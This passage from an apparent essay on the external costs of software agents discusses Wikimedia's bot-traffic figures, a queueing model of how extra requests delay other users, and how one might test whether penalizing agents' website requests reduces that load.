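The clearest measurements of the load that software agents place on others come from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, the foundation reports that its bandwidth use has grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated programs. Its employees Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that demand has risen especially for its 144 million images, videos and other files.

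Some requests cost far more than others. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers and can send them out cheaply. A request for a page that few people read goes to its core data centre, which is much more expensive. People tend to read the same popular pages, whereas a program that collects everything also asks for the obscure ones. According to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025), programs account for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. If both figures cover the same kinds of request, an automated page view causes on average

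$$\frac{0.65/0.35}{0.35/0.65} \approx 3.4$$

times as much expensive traffic as a human one. A flat charge for each page view would therefore undercharge these programs.

The programs also visit Wikimedia's bug tracker and the pages where developers review code, so they can slow down volunteers' work. Techdirt reports that many open-source projects are struggling with the same kind of traffic, and that suing, as some companies have done, is not practical for them.

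Much of this traffic comes from companies collecting text to train models, and the figures don't separate it from traffic by agents carrying out a user's task. They show how much automated reading can cost a public service, but not how much of that cost today's agents cause. An agent that looks up one well-known article probably costs Wikimedia no more than a person does.

#### Where the comparison with wear fails

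A scratch stays in the floor after the robot has left, but a slow website recovers as soon as the traffic stops. The harm from a request depends mostly on when it arrives. In a simple model of a server that can handle μ requests a second and receives λ at random times, one more request adds

$$\frac{\mu}{(\mu-\lambda)^2}$$

seconds to the total time that everyone spends waiting, including its own. For a server that can handle 100 requests a second, that is 0.04 seconds at half load, 1 second at 90% and 100 seconds at 99%. A job that could run at three in the morning may therefore cost other users almost nothing then and a good deal at noon. No such choice exists for a scratched floor.

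A software agent can also save a web page and reread it without putting more load on the website, whereas a robot that drags crates across a floor keeps scratching it. The software agent itself doesn't wear out, since its operator can restore it from a backup, so it has no wear to penalize as a gearbox does.

Other effects are more like wear. Stale records, unneeded files and hastily written code slow later work. A volunteer who spends every evening blocking crawlers or rejecting poor contributions may quit and not return when the traffic falls. A designer should estimate the cost of cleaning up or finding a new maintainer, as with refinishing a floor. For temporary load, it makes more sense to limit how many requests the agent sends and raise their price at busy times.

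### Comparing without a control group

Nearly all the figures from working machines come from comparing one period with another, or a measurement with a prediction. On Earth, Toupet and colleagues could make a more direct comparison by driving the same ground with traction control on and off, but they explain that on Mars the scientific work took priority. Switching traction control off for every other stretch between inspections would have separated its effect from that of the terrain, but it would also have risked wheels that nobody can replace. With one rover and seven inspections, the answer might still have been unclear.

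An airline is in a much better position, because it can assign the cost index to flights at random. Suppose that the true difference between the two settings is $25 a flight and that the cost of similar flights varies with a standard deviation of $500. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the airline needs about

$$2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{500}{25}\right)^2 \approx 6{,}300$$

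flights at each setting. At 200 flights a day, that takes about two months. Engine wear would take years to show, and each engine would have to keep the same setting throughout.

Software agents should be the easiest to test, since an operator can run thousands of identical copies and penalize half of them for each request to an outside website. The operator would soon learn how much the penalty raises the token bill or lowers the success rate. This test would not show whether the penalty helps the websites, because both groups visit the same servers and their loads are combined. To find that out, the operator would have to apply the penalty at some websites and not at others, then ask the people who run the sites how they were affected.
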